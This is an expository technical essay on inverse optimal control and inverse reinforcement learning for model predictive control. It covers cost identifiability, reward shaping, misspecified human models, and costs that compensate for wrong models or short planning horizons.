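An observer of MPC sees only the first action of each plan. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, worked out what an observer can infer about the cost from those first actions when the model is linear and the cost is quadratic. Their cost uses the same weights for every predicted state and has no term that multiplies state by action, so their analysis does not cover the shaped costs in the cart table.

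Suppose the state consists of n numbers and the action of m. The first action is always a fixed matrix times the state, plus a fixed offset if the cost has linear terms such as 3x. The matrix has mn entries and the offset has m, so however long an observer watches, they can determine at most m(n + 1) unknown weights from the behaviour, or mn if there are no linear terms. K observations can determine at most Km weights, because each one supplies only m numbers. For a machine with four state variables and one motor, a full quadratic cost on the state has ten separate weights, but the behaviour supplies only four numbers to determine them.

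Staying within these limits does not guarantee a unique answer. Suppose the cart has momentum, so that a push u changes its speed v at once but its position p only one step later. The next position is p + v, and the next speed is v + u. The cost is u² plus unknown weights on p² and v². With two unknowns and two entries in the matrix, the count allows recovery. But a one-step planner cannot affect the next position, so it behaves the same whether the weight on p² is zero or a thousand. A two-step planner can behave differently depending on that weight. With a weight of 1 on v² and the cart at rest 10 from the mark, it does nothing if the weight on p² is zero, and pushes by about −2.9 if that weight is 1.

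Linear terms can make costs with quite different meanings look alike. Return to the simple cart with one step of lookahead, and compare two costs:

- (x₁ − 2)² + u², which aims for a point 2 to the right of the mark
- x₁² + (u − 2)², which aims for the mark but treats a push of 2 as ideal

Both costs give a push of 1 − x/2, and both bring the cart to rest at 2. If the motor weakens by half and the engineers correct the model, the cart still stops at 2 under the first cost but stops at 4 under the second. Jin and colleagues prove that when the linear weights on state and action are both unknown and unrestricted, behaviour can never separate them. One exact observation gives all the information about these weights that behaviour can provide.

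When the quadratic weights are unknown, more observations can help only if they come from new directions in the state space. If the cost has no linear terms, the first action is linear in the state, so exact observations at two states determine the action at every weighted combination of them, and observing it there adds nothing. Suppose an observer sees the cart with momentum only when it is at rest, at various distances from the mark. From one observation away from the mark, they can work out how it acts at rest anywhere, but more observations at rest won't help them learn how it acts when moving. If the cost has linear terms, the same holds for combinations whose weights add up to 1.

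The same reasoning explains why an observer can predict the expert's actions without knowing the cost. Every cost that fits the data gives the same first action at the observed states, and therefore at all combinations of those states. If the observed states span all directions, every such cost predicts the expert perfectly everywhere. Jin and colleagues show that outside the region the observations cover, the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from that region.

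The guarantee applies when the model and horizon stay the same, but then a linear rule fitted to the actions would predict just as well as the learned cost. Correct predictions at new states are therefore weak evidence that a learned cost is the right one.

A changed horizon is a harder test, and Jin and colleagues tried one in simulation. Their system had two state variables and one input, and the expert planned ten steps ahead. They inferred the state weights from eight observed actions, shortened the horizon, and predicted the expert's actions at 1,000 new states. The mean errors were:

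| Method | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost inferred from first actions, then planning again | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Cost inferred as if the data came from a single long plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Linear rule fitted to the actions | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The linear rule did worst because it has no horizon to shorten. Being able to shorten the horizon is a real advantage of keeping the planner. Even the best method was inexact, though its data contained no noise. It had to infer three unknown weights from a policy with two entries, so by Jin and colleagues' own limit, the data could not in general identify the expert's cost. The test also left the model unchanged.

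### Moving cost between the steps and the end

The shaped costs in the cart table look odd enough to make an engineer suspicious. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) describes a kind of shaping that doesn't look odd. It is possible whenever a machine has fewer inputs than state variables, as most vehicles and robots do.

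The cart with momentum shows how two different costs can produce the same behaviour. In continuous time, its position p changes at the rate v, and the push u changes v. The stage cost is p² + v² + u², and the terminal cost is p² + v². Since p² changes at the rate 2pv, adding up −pv over a run gives half the starting value of p² minus half the final value. Adding −pv to the stage cost and 0.5p² to the terminal cost therefore raises every plan's total by the same amount, half the starting value of p².

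The new stage cost, p² − pv + v² + u², is never negative and has no term that multiplies the state by the push. The new terminal cost, 1.5p² + v², still penalises distance. Both would pass the checks that catch a terminal cost of −2x². But the term −pv lowers the stage cost while the cart is moving away from the mark, and a reader could easily mistake this for a preference for moving away.

These two costs also remain equivalent if the motor weakens, because the cancellation relies only on position changing at the rate v. They would stop being equivalent if the wheels slipped and the measured speed no longer matched the cart's motion. So whether a corrected model exposes a shaped cost depends on which equation the correction changes.

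Yu and colleagues show that restricting the terminal cost can remove this freedom. They require the terminal weights to be a known multiple of the stage weights on the state, and they fix the overall scale. In the example, 1.5p² + v² is not a multiple of p² − pv + v², so the restriction excludes the shaped version. The true cost is then unique if no remaining change in the weights would leave the observed control law optimal. Designers must know the multiple in advance, and a learned terminal cost that also represents all costs beyond the horizon would generally violate the restriction.

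Yu and colleagues can recover the model along with the cost if, in addition, the controller's response to a given state varies enough during the run. It can vary this way when the end time is fixed, because less of the future remains at each step. MPC with a fixed linear model and quadratic cost does not meet this condition, because it solves the same planning problem at every step and so always responds to a given state in the same way.

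### What restores uniqueness

Fixing the form of the cost removes many of the alternatives. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, study costs made of known terms with unknown weights, plus a fixed penalty on effort. They prove that the true weights are unique among nearby ones if every small change to the weights, including changes to several at once, changes the behaviour. They assume that behaviour varies smoothly with the weights at that point. The driving reward that penalised both collisions and repairs would fail this test if every collision led to the same repair bill, because moving weight from one term to the other would not change the behaviour.

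Limits on the controls can also make different weights produce the same behaviour. Suppose the simple cart's motor cannot push harder than 5, and the planner looks one step ahead with an unknown terminal weight. When the cart is at 10, every weight of 1 or more gives a push of −5. An observer can tell these weights apart only by seeing the cart closer to the mark.

Another useful restriction is to make the reward depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues prove that, when transitions are deterministic, such a reward is unique up to a constant if and only if a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The condition fails for a machine that must alternate between loading and unloading. Adding c to the reward in every loading state and subtracting c/γ in every unloading state, where γ is the discount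 factor, would leave its choices unchanged.

That theorem concerns agents that choose partly at random and favour better actions, so that their choice frequencies show how much they prefer one action to another. Without the restriction to states, Cao and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with such an agent's behaviour are exactly those of the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over next states).

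Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, λ is the amount of randomness, and v can be any function of the state. This v is the agent's value function, and behaviour in a single environment does not constrain it. With five states and three actions, there are 15 rewards to find, but the action probabilities give only ten independent numbers because they must add up to 1 in each state. The five values of v are therefore undetermined.

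Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which is higher for actions the agent already takes more often. An agent with this reward doesn't need to plan ahead, because the reward already includes everything planning would have worked out. The reward reproduces the original behaviour exactly without revealing its purpose, much like the cart cost whose terminal penalty was zero. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

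Observing behaviour under the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors, can determine v. Each case gives a set of equations that the true reward must satisfy. Cao and colleagues prove that the two sets together determine the reward up to a constant, provided the cases differ in the right way. The cart table illustrates this with exactly optimal planners. With the old motor, all four costs make the planner push by half the distance. If an expert pushes by 0.4 of the distance with the weaker motor, and the table lists the only candidates, its cost must be the one in the first row. Changing the discount factor can also distinguish costs. If the planner counts the terminal cost at half its value, the original cost gives a push of a third of the distance and the cost shaped by 3x² gives two-thirds. Changing the horizon would not help, because at any given horizon these costs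 all produce the same push.

Observing behaviour in both cases does not reveal a changed reward if shaping can produce that same reward in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in this form. The cart with momentum is an example. The change of −pv leaves its behaviour the same whether the motor is strong or weak, so watching the cart with both motors would not reveal the change. For linear-quadratic problems, Cao and colleagues state that changing the discount factor is always enough to reveal such a change.

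Exactly optimal experts reveal less about their reward, because they never show how close the alternatives were. Cao and colleagues cite work by Kareem Amin and others showing that observing such an expert in suitably chosen environments can still identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant. All of these results assume that the expert keeps the same reward and replans for each environment. A learned controller that had memorised its actions would not meet that assumption.

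The environments also need to differ enough that the two costs produce measurably different pushes. With the motor at 90% of its strength and the cart at 10, the original cost gives a push of −4.97 and the cost shaped by 3x² gives −5.04, a gap that a small error in the recorded actions could hide. At half strength the pushes are −4 and −5.7.

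## Costs inferred from people who do not plan as assumed

People are seldom exactly optimal for any cost. They misjudge how long a job will take, look only a short way ahead and make slips. An inverse method that treats their behaviour as optimal can fit these flaws only by building them into the cost it infers.

Suppose a person controlling the simple cart from the earlier examples cares equally about distance and effort but thinks only one step ahead, so they push by half the distance to the mark. An observer who assumes the person plans over an infinite horizon finds that a weight of 0.5 on squared distance explains this behaviour perfectly. The observer therefore mistakes short-sightedness for tolerance of distance and concludes that the person cares half as much about distance as about effort.

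A planner with this cost and an infinite horizon matches the person's behavior exactly until something changes. If the motor weakens by half, the person knows it, and the planner's model is updated to match, the planner pushes by 0.59 of the distance. The person would push by 0.40, and the best long-run push under the person's own weights is 0.78, so the inferred cost predicts neither what the person would do nor what they would want done.

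*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before it is due, and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant that optimizes this inferred reward could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

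### Behaviour fixes only a pair

An observer might hope to infer the person's habits along with the cost. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not allow this. Their argument starts from three premises:

- The observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every state.
- The person's behaviour comes from a reward and a rule that turns rewards into actions.
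- The observer assumes nothing about that rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule a planner, but it need not search for anything, so "decision rule" is a clearer name. A decision rule that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed behaviour fits the data perfectly whatever the reward is, so every reward is consistent with the data. They also cite earlier work by Tom Everitt and others, which showed that whatever policy a machine then follows, under some possible reward it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

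A case with two actions shows the problem. A person can pull a left lever, which moves a cart towards a mark, or a right lever, which moves it away. They always pull the left one. Three explanations fit:

| Decision rule | Reward for approaching | Reward for moving away | Lever pulled | A machine that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Left | Approaches the mark |
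| Choose the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Left | Moves away |
| Pull left regardless | 0 | 0 | Left | Could do either |

If the experimenter swaps the wiring and the person switches to the right lever, this rules out a habit of always pulling left. But an agent with the opposite reward that always chooses the lower-reward option would also switch. It would match the rational agent in every further experiment, because the two reversals cancel out. Watching an expert in new environments therefore cannot expose this reversal, although it can expose a shaped cost. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that no data can change the relative probability of two explanations that make the same predictions.

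A person who always seeks what they least want sounds absurd, so it is natural to prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the reward and the decision rule. Applying the rule to the reward gives the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can have a program much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour itself. Yet three useless pairs need hardly anything more than that:

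- a reward of zero everywhere, with a rule that outputs the behaviour
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a rule that takes the highest immediate reward
- the same reward with its sign reversed, with a rule that takes the lowest

These pairs are always among the simplest. Simplicity doesn't distinguish the intended pair from its reverse either, because reversing both parts adds only two minus signs to the program.

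The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language that gives the intended pair the shortest program, but they would have to know the intended pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the useless ones. A reasonable pair would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine by less. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Even if it is false, the reversed pair is still as simple as the intended one.

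Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### Knowing the machine's search

An explicit planner solves only part of the problem. Engineers wrote its search and know that it picks the plan with the lowest cost, so they can interpret the machine's own choices without considering whether it maximizes cost instead.

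When engineers fit a planner's cost to a person's actions, they treat the person as if they used the planner's model, horizon and search. The planner's code doesn't show whether the person did. In the cart example, anyone can check in the code that the machine minimises 0.5x² + u² over a long horizon, but not that the person weighted distance twice as heavily and looked one step ahead.

The problem is smaller when the demonstrator is a program. The camera-guided racer learned from a 25-step planner, so its designers could look up the expert's cost and horizon. With human demonstrators, engineers have to assume a decision rule, so it matters how much harm a wrong assumption does.

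### Harmless errors and damaging ones

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which wrong assumptions about a person's behaviour still lead to the right reward when data are unlimited. If an observer assumes perfectly optimal behaviour but the person follows any other rule, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward.

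A common alternative is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where value includes future rewards and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose a person picks the better of two actions 80% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the two values differ by 1.39. If β is actually 2, they differ by 0.69. The observer overestimates every other difference by the same factor, so a wrong β affects only the scale of the inferred reward.

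Now suppose the person picks the better action 80% of the time whether the difference is 1 or 100. The observer infers a difference of 1.39 in both cases. The inferred reward still identifies the better actions, and Skalse and Abate prove that this holds for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. But the inferred reward penalizes a trivial slip and a disaster equally, so a planner that has to risk one or the other would not try harder to avoid the disaster.

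A wrong discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose the observer assumes the person discounts by 0.98 per step. Potential shaping can then add 980 to the reward for entering an irrelevant room, −20 for each further step there, and −1,000 for leaving. These amounts cancel for someone who discounts by 0.98, so the observer cannot tell whether they belong in the reward. Suppose a planner later uses the person's real factor. If that factor is 0.99, entering the room and staying there adds −1,000 to a plan's score, which counts against plans that do so. If it is 0.97, doing the same adds about 333, which favors those plans.

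Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that any error, however small, in the discount factor or the dynamics that the observer assumes the person plans with can leave the inferred reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. In their first paper, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the results for the discount factor and dynamics should apply to most models of behaviour.

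Under the Boltzmann model, a tiny error in the recorded behaviour could also reverse an inferred preference when that preference is very slight. A person who slightly favours an action might choose it 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference 49.75%. Requiring a larger reward doesn't help, because shaping can make the reward larger without affecting behaviour.

Hong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that under certain conditions a more accurate model of the person gives a more accurate inferred reward. In their simulations with various biases, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate object that the conditions require a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists. They also object to the measure of error, because it can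 treat two rewards as close even if they rank policies in opposite orders.

The two sides disagree partly because they allow different ranges of rewards. The worst cases need a reward flexible enough to contain large shaping terms, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards might rule out these cases. A cost with a few named terms can contain much less shaping than a neural network can. In the cart example, a badly wrong horizon only halved one weight. But the restriction helps only if the person's real cost fits the chosen terms. If the person cares about something that has no term, its effects have to be fitted by changing the other weights.

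### Learning the habits from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision rule instead of assuming it. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned optimally, while others looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 also made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how the demonstrators turned rewards into actions, then used gradients through the network to infer the rewards.

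They gave the network one of two kinds of help, both of which are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. In the first version, they began by training it on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. In the second, they trained it to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the decision rule and the rewards together. To score an inferred reward, they planned optimally with it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The average was 89.5% for the first version and 86.4% for the second, compared with 79.7% for the same network under an assumption of Boltzmann behaviour and 67.0% under an assumption of optimality.

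The network was also a worse planner than an exact algorithm. With an optimal demonstrator, rewards inferred through an exact planner earned 98.1%, about ten points more than those inferred through the learned rule. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact planner did well with demonstrators who had biases but made no random errors. It earned only 8.7% when an otherwise optimal demonstrator made random errors, and it averaged 71.9% across all 12 demonstrators, well below the learned rules.

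They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after they moved the walls and kept the rewards the same. The results for the optimal demonstrator were:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned rule, first trained to imitate an optimal agent | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned rule with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

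The method that predicted actions best had learned an almost worthless reward. Nothing tied its decision rule to sensible behaviour, so training found a rule and a reward that together predicted actions well but did not correctly separate what the demonstrator wanted from how it chose actions, as the theorem allows. The exact planner's low accuracy is weaker evidence, because many states had several equally good actions and a method could easily pick a different one from the demonstrator. Shah and colleagues used no human data, so these figures don't show how large the effect would be with people.

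*Human irrationality* (2021) later found that biases can also help an observer who knows about them. In its example, a person is near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so their choice doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing their preference.

### Costs inferred from reaching movements

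Movement researchers have used inverse optimal control to investigate what the nervous system minimises. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) asked 20 people to touch a vertical bar with their eyes closed, starting from five arm postures. Participants could touch the bar at any height, which made the predictions of different costs easier to tell apart. The best fit to the 2,000 movements combined mechanical work with joint acceleration, and the researchers concluded that people limit the energy they use while keeping their joints moving smoothly.

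Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed data from 15 of the same participants and reached a different conclusion. Their cost had seven terms, including hand speed, energy, joint acceleration and changes in joint torque, and its weights could change during the movement. Joint acceleration dominated, torque change contributed in the middle of the reach, and energy mattered little.

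They report that one cost shared by all participants and postures predicted joint angles with an average error of 11.17 degrees, compared with 15.44 degrees for Berret and colleagues' fixed weights, a 27% improvement. But their errors for the five postures average about 12.5 degrees, which makes the improvement about 19%. The 11.17 figure is probably a copying mistake, because it is also the error for a single posture in another of their experiments. About three-quarters of the improvement comes from two of the five postures.

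Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the earlier energy explanation may not be identifiable, because many combinations of terms can produce equally poor fits. The same doubt applies to their own cost, which has far more adjustable weights and is still off by about 12.5 degrees. In another reaching experiment, *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016) found no significant difference between a cost based only on the geometry of the motion (average error 6.2 centimetres) and one that also included forces and energy (5.5 centimetres).

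The acceleration term may also stand in for noise in muscle commands, which Mehrdad and colleagues leave out of their model of the arm. They explain that this noise grows with the strength of the command, so avoiding large accelerations reduces it. A person who only wanted to touch the bar accurately might therefore move smoothly, and the fitting procedure would attribute this to a dislike of acceleration. A robot with precise motors using this cost would move gently even though accuracy didn't require it.

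None of these fits tested the cost on a new task. The closest test was in a smaller study of the same data, *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025), which fitted weights to one person's movements and used them to predict another's. The error on the second person was 8.2 degrees with eight sets of weights over the course of the reach and 11.5 degrees with a single set, so the extra weights captured more than the first person's quirks. But the second person made the same movements from the same postures, so a direct fit to the trajectories might also have predicted them.

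The 2025 study calls its cost functions explainable but leaves for future work the tests that would show what each term does, such as removing one and seeing how the predictions change. The 2026 study, which describes its terms as interpretable, doesn't report such tests either.

The method behind both studies did get a harder test, though not with people. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) recommend costs with named terms as interpretable tools for understanding human movement. They generated a demonstration for a simulated robot arm from a cost with known weights, inferred a cost from the demonstration, and then moved the obstacles and the goal. They planned paths with both costs and scored them by the true one. The learned cost's path scored 14% higher than the true cost's path in the original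 scene and twice as high in the new one. In the new scene, the arm hit the obstacles when it followed the true cost's path and avoided them when it followed the learned cost's path. The learned cost may have been more useful there, but it did not reveal what the demonstrator was minimising, even though the demonstrator planned exactly as the method assumed.

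## Costs that make up for a wrong model or a short horizon

The weights of a learned cost can reflect a person's habits if engineers fit them to that person's actions, or the planner's faults if engineers train them for good performance. Suppose the simple cart makes a single move from x, and the designers penalize the push u and the remaining distance. The true cost is u² + (x + u)², so the best push is −x/2. The planner's model includes only half the motor's true effect and predicts that the cart will move to x + 0.5u.

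With a weight of 1 on squared distance, this planner pushes by only 0.4 of the distance. With a weight of w, it pushes by 0.5w/(1 + 0.25w) of the distance, which equals one half when w is 4/3. Training on the true cost therefore raises the weight from 1 to 4/3, although the designers care about distance exactly as much as before. Starting from x = 1, the possible combinations are:

| Planner's model | Weight on distance | Push | True cost |
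|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.5u (wrong) | 1 | −0.400 | 0.520 |
| x + 0.5u (wrong) | 4/3 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| x + u (correct) | 4/3 | −0.571 | 0.510 |
| x + u (correct) | 1 | −0.500 | 0.500 |

If an engineer corrects the model but keeps the trained weight, the planner pushes by 4/7 of the distance and the true cost rises from 0.500 to 0.510. The controller gets worse because the weight still compensates for an error the model no longer has. A larger original error makes the increase larger. If the model had assumed a fifth of the motor's true strength, training would have raised the weight to 2.78, and correcting the model would then have raised the true cost to 0.61.

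### A cost for every wrong model

In that example, one weight was enough to cancel the model's error. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a suitable cost exists for almost any model. (NMPC is MPC with a nonlinear model.) Their theorem uses two quantities that describe the real system under the designers' stage cost L and discount factor γ:

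- V*(s) is the value function, the total future cost from state s if every action is the best one.
- Q*(s, a) is the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It equals L(s, a) + γE[V*(real next state)], where E stands for the average over chance.

The planner gets V* as its terminal cost and the following stage cost:

L̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[V*(predicted next state)]

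Its first action is then the best action for the real system, whatever the horizon and however wrong the model.

To see why, take a three-step plan and a model that predicts a single next state each time. The plan starts at s₀ and passes through the predicted states s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its total cost is:

[Q*(s₀, a₀) − γV*(s₁)] + γ[Q*(s₁, a₁) − γV*(s₂)] + γ²[Q*(s₂, a₂) − γV*(s₃)] + γ³V*(s₃)

The last two V* terms cancel. Pairing each remaining V* with the Q* of the same state gives:

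Q*(s₀, a₀) + γ[Q*(s₁, a₁) − V*(s₁)] + γ²[Q*(s₂, a₂) − V*(s₂)]

V* is the lowest value that Q* can take in a state, so neither bracket can be negative, and each is zero when the plan takes the best action in that state. The model determines the states s₁ and s₂, but the planner can make both brackets zero whatever those states are. That leaves only Q*(s₀, a₀), which is lowest for the truly best first action. The same cancellation works for any number of steps. It also works for a model that predicts probabilities, provided the plan can choose each later action after seeing the predicted outcome.

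Writing out Q* shows what the new cost contains:

L̂(s, a) = L(s, a) + γ(E[V*(real next state)] − E[V*(predicted next state)])

L̂ is the designers' cost plus a correction for the model's error, measured in future cost. The correction raises an action's cost when the model predicts a better state than the system will reach, and lowers it when the model predicts a worse one. If the model is exact, the correction is zero and L̂ equals the designers' cost.

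The theorem requires V* to have a finite average over the states that the model predicts under the best policy. This matters because Gros and Zanon treat a broken constraint as an infinite cost. Suppose the best push stops the cart just short of a barrier, but the model predicts the cart will pass it. Their formula then gives that push an infinite cost, so the planner rejects the best action.

For the cart that makes a single move, the formula gives a stage cost L̂ of xu + 1.75u² and a terminal cost of x². The planner then makes the same push as it does with a weight of 4/3, but predicts a different total cost. Starting from x = 1, it predicts the true cost of 0.5 with L̂ and 1.0 with the weight of 4/3. Imitation can't distinguish the two because it compares only actions. Q-learning also compares predicted costs, so it favours L̂. Neither cost gives the best push once the model is corrected.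 With L̂ and the right motor strength, the planner pushes by 0.545 of the distance, for a true cost of 0.504 instead of 0.5.

### Reading a corrected cost

Gros and Zanon's own linear example shows how strange a corrected cost can look. The real system moves from x to x + u, and the designers charge x² + 2u² per step with no discounting. The best push is half the distance, and V* is 2x². The planner's model predicts 2x + u, as if the distance doubled whenever the controller did nothing. Their formula then gives this stage cost:

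−5x² − 4xu + 2u²

Read as a goal, the first term rewards distance from the target. Yet a planner that minimises this cost, with 2x² as its terminal cost, moves the system towards the target, from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5. The planner's predictions are also misleading. At 10, its plan shows the system moving to 15 and then to 22.5, and only the first push in that plan is right for the real system.

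Because the predicted path grows, a small error in the terminal cost can have large effects. If the terminal weight is 2.1 instead of 2, a ten-step planner pushes by 1.32 times the distance, and the true long-run cost rises from 2x² to about 5x². If the weight is 1.9, a five-step planner has no best plan, because a bigger push always lowers the predicted cost. With no terminal cost, a one-step planner pushes away from the mark by the full distance. Gros and Zanon show that a long horizon makes the terminal cost unimportant only if V* approaches zero along the path the model predicts under the best policy.

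Engineers may never see a stage cost as odd as this one. In a simulation of an evaporator, a plant that concentrates a liquid by boiling it, Gros and Zanon let training add a cost on the current state, which no action can change. This addition allows potential shaping to keep the stage cost positive. The trained stage cost was an ordinary positive penalty, but when they undid the shaping to approximate the plant's economic cost, the result was no longer positive everywhere.

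A difference in discounting changes the cost even when the model is exact. Designers may discount future costs while the planner does not, because undiscounted MPC is easier to prove stable. Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022) show in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control* that, to make up for this difference, the planner's stage cost has to be L − (1 − γ)E[V*(next state)]. For the simple cart with a cost of x² + u² and a discount factor of 0.9, V* is 1.588x², and the stage cost becomes x² + u² − 0.159(x + u)². The last term adds a small reward, which the designers never wanted, for leaving the cart far from the mark.

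The evaporator also tests whether training makes up for the model's errors. The plant has to keep the product's concentration at 25% or more. In the simulated plant, the feed and the temperatures fluctuate, but the planner's model treats them as constant. Gros and Zanon trained the planner's costs, its bounds on the state and a constant correction to the model. The trained planner held the concentration higher than before, which reduced violations of the limit and cut the total cost by about 7%. The designers did not want a stronger product, so the extra concentration was a safety margin against fluctuations that the model left out.

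They then repeated the training in a simulated plant that matched the model exactly, and the parameters hardly moved. This is good evidence that the model's errors had caused the earlier changes. But the planner started from well-tuned settings, so the result doesn't show that training finds the designers' cost whenever the model is exact. In another run they started from a naive guess, and the parameters had not settled after 100,000 steps.

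Gros and Zanon acknowledge that a planner's adjustable cost can rarely match their formula exactly. L̂ can be very intricate, and anyone who knew the real system well enough to compute it would not need the wrong model. In practice, engineers choose a simple form for the cost and train it to come as close to L̂ as possible.

### Tuned rewards for a short-sighted forager

Nine years before this theorem, Sorg and colleagues measured the benefit of giving limited planners a different goal. They simulated a bird on a 3×3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designers want the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so their reward is 1 when it eats and 0 otherwise. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead with a model learned from experience. When the worm is too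 far away to reach in that many steps, every plan scores zero and the bird moves at random.

The researchers gave the bird a reward with two weights, one on eating and one on recency. Recency is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so a positive weight rewards the bird for doing things it has not done lately. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms.

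At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so it acts at random with either the designers' reward or the tuned one. At depth 8 or more it can always plan a route to the worm, and no reward beats the designers' own. Between these depths the tuned reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as looking two steps further ahead with the designers' reward.

In another experiment, the bird could plan almost without limit but saw the worm only when standing on it. Its model also ignored what it could have remembered about places it had already searched. The results, averaged over 200 trials of 200,000 steps, were:

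| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Plans with the designers' reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Plans with the tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Has no such limits | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that maximised the designers' reward did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because its model treats worms as appearing by chance at the end of a corridor. The bird can therefore wait where it last ate, which is the one place the next worm cannot appear. The tuned reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on recency. Someone who read those weights as a goal would conclude that the designers mainly wanted the bird to keep moving.

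A reward that makes up for an agent's limit can still work in a new environment. In one variant of the grid, the bird's location sensor could not tell two dark squares apart. In another, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model could not represent how the wind depended on the worm's position. This time the researchers included a reward term for the model's recent prediction errors. The reward they tuned for the dark squares weighted eating at 0.267 and prediction errors at −0.963, so the bird avoided places it could not predict.

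With this same reward on the windy grid, the bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for a reward tuned to that grid and 0.0335 for the designers' own reward. The reward still worked because the bird had the same kind of limit in both environments and could compensate for it in the same way. Good performance in a new environment is therefore weak evidence that a learned cost represents a goal, unless the test also changes the planner's model or horizon.

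Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of a separate reward disappears as an agent's limits are removed. The results at different planning depths fit this conjecture. Gros and Zanon's theorem implies a version of it, since a planner with an exact model and V* as its terminal cost already chooses the best actions using the designers' stage cost. But the conjecture is only about performance, so even an unlimited planner could end up with a shaped version of the designers' cost.

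### Planning alone does not constrain behaviour

Trying out candidate rewards one at a time is slow. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, introduced a faster method called policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which improves the reward while the agent acts. It treats the reward's weights as settings of the controller and repeats four steps:

1. Plan a fixed number of steps ahead with the current reward, and give each available action a score.
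2. Pick an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.
3. Calculate how a small change in each reward weight would have changed the probability of that action.
4. Observe the designers' reward, and adjust the weights to make recent actions more likely, in proportion to that reward.

The calculation in step 3 works backwards through the plan, much as the gradient methods for MPC do. The designers' reward is used only in step 4, so training never compares the planner's reward with it.

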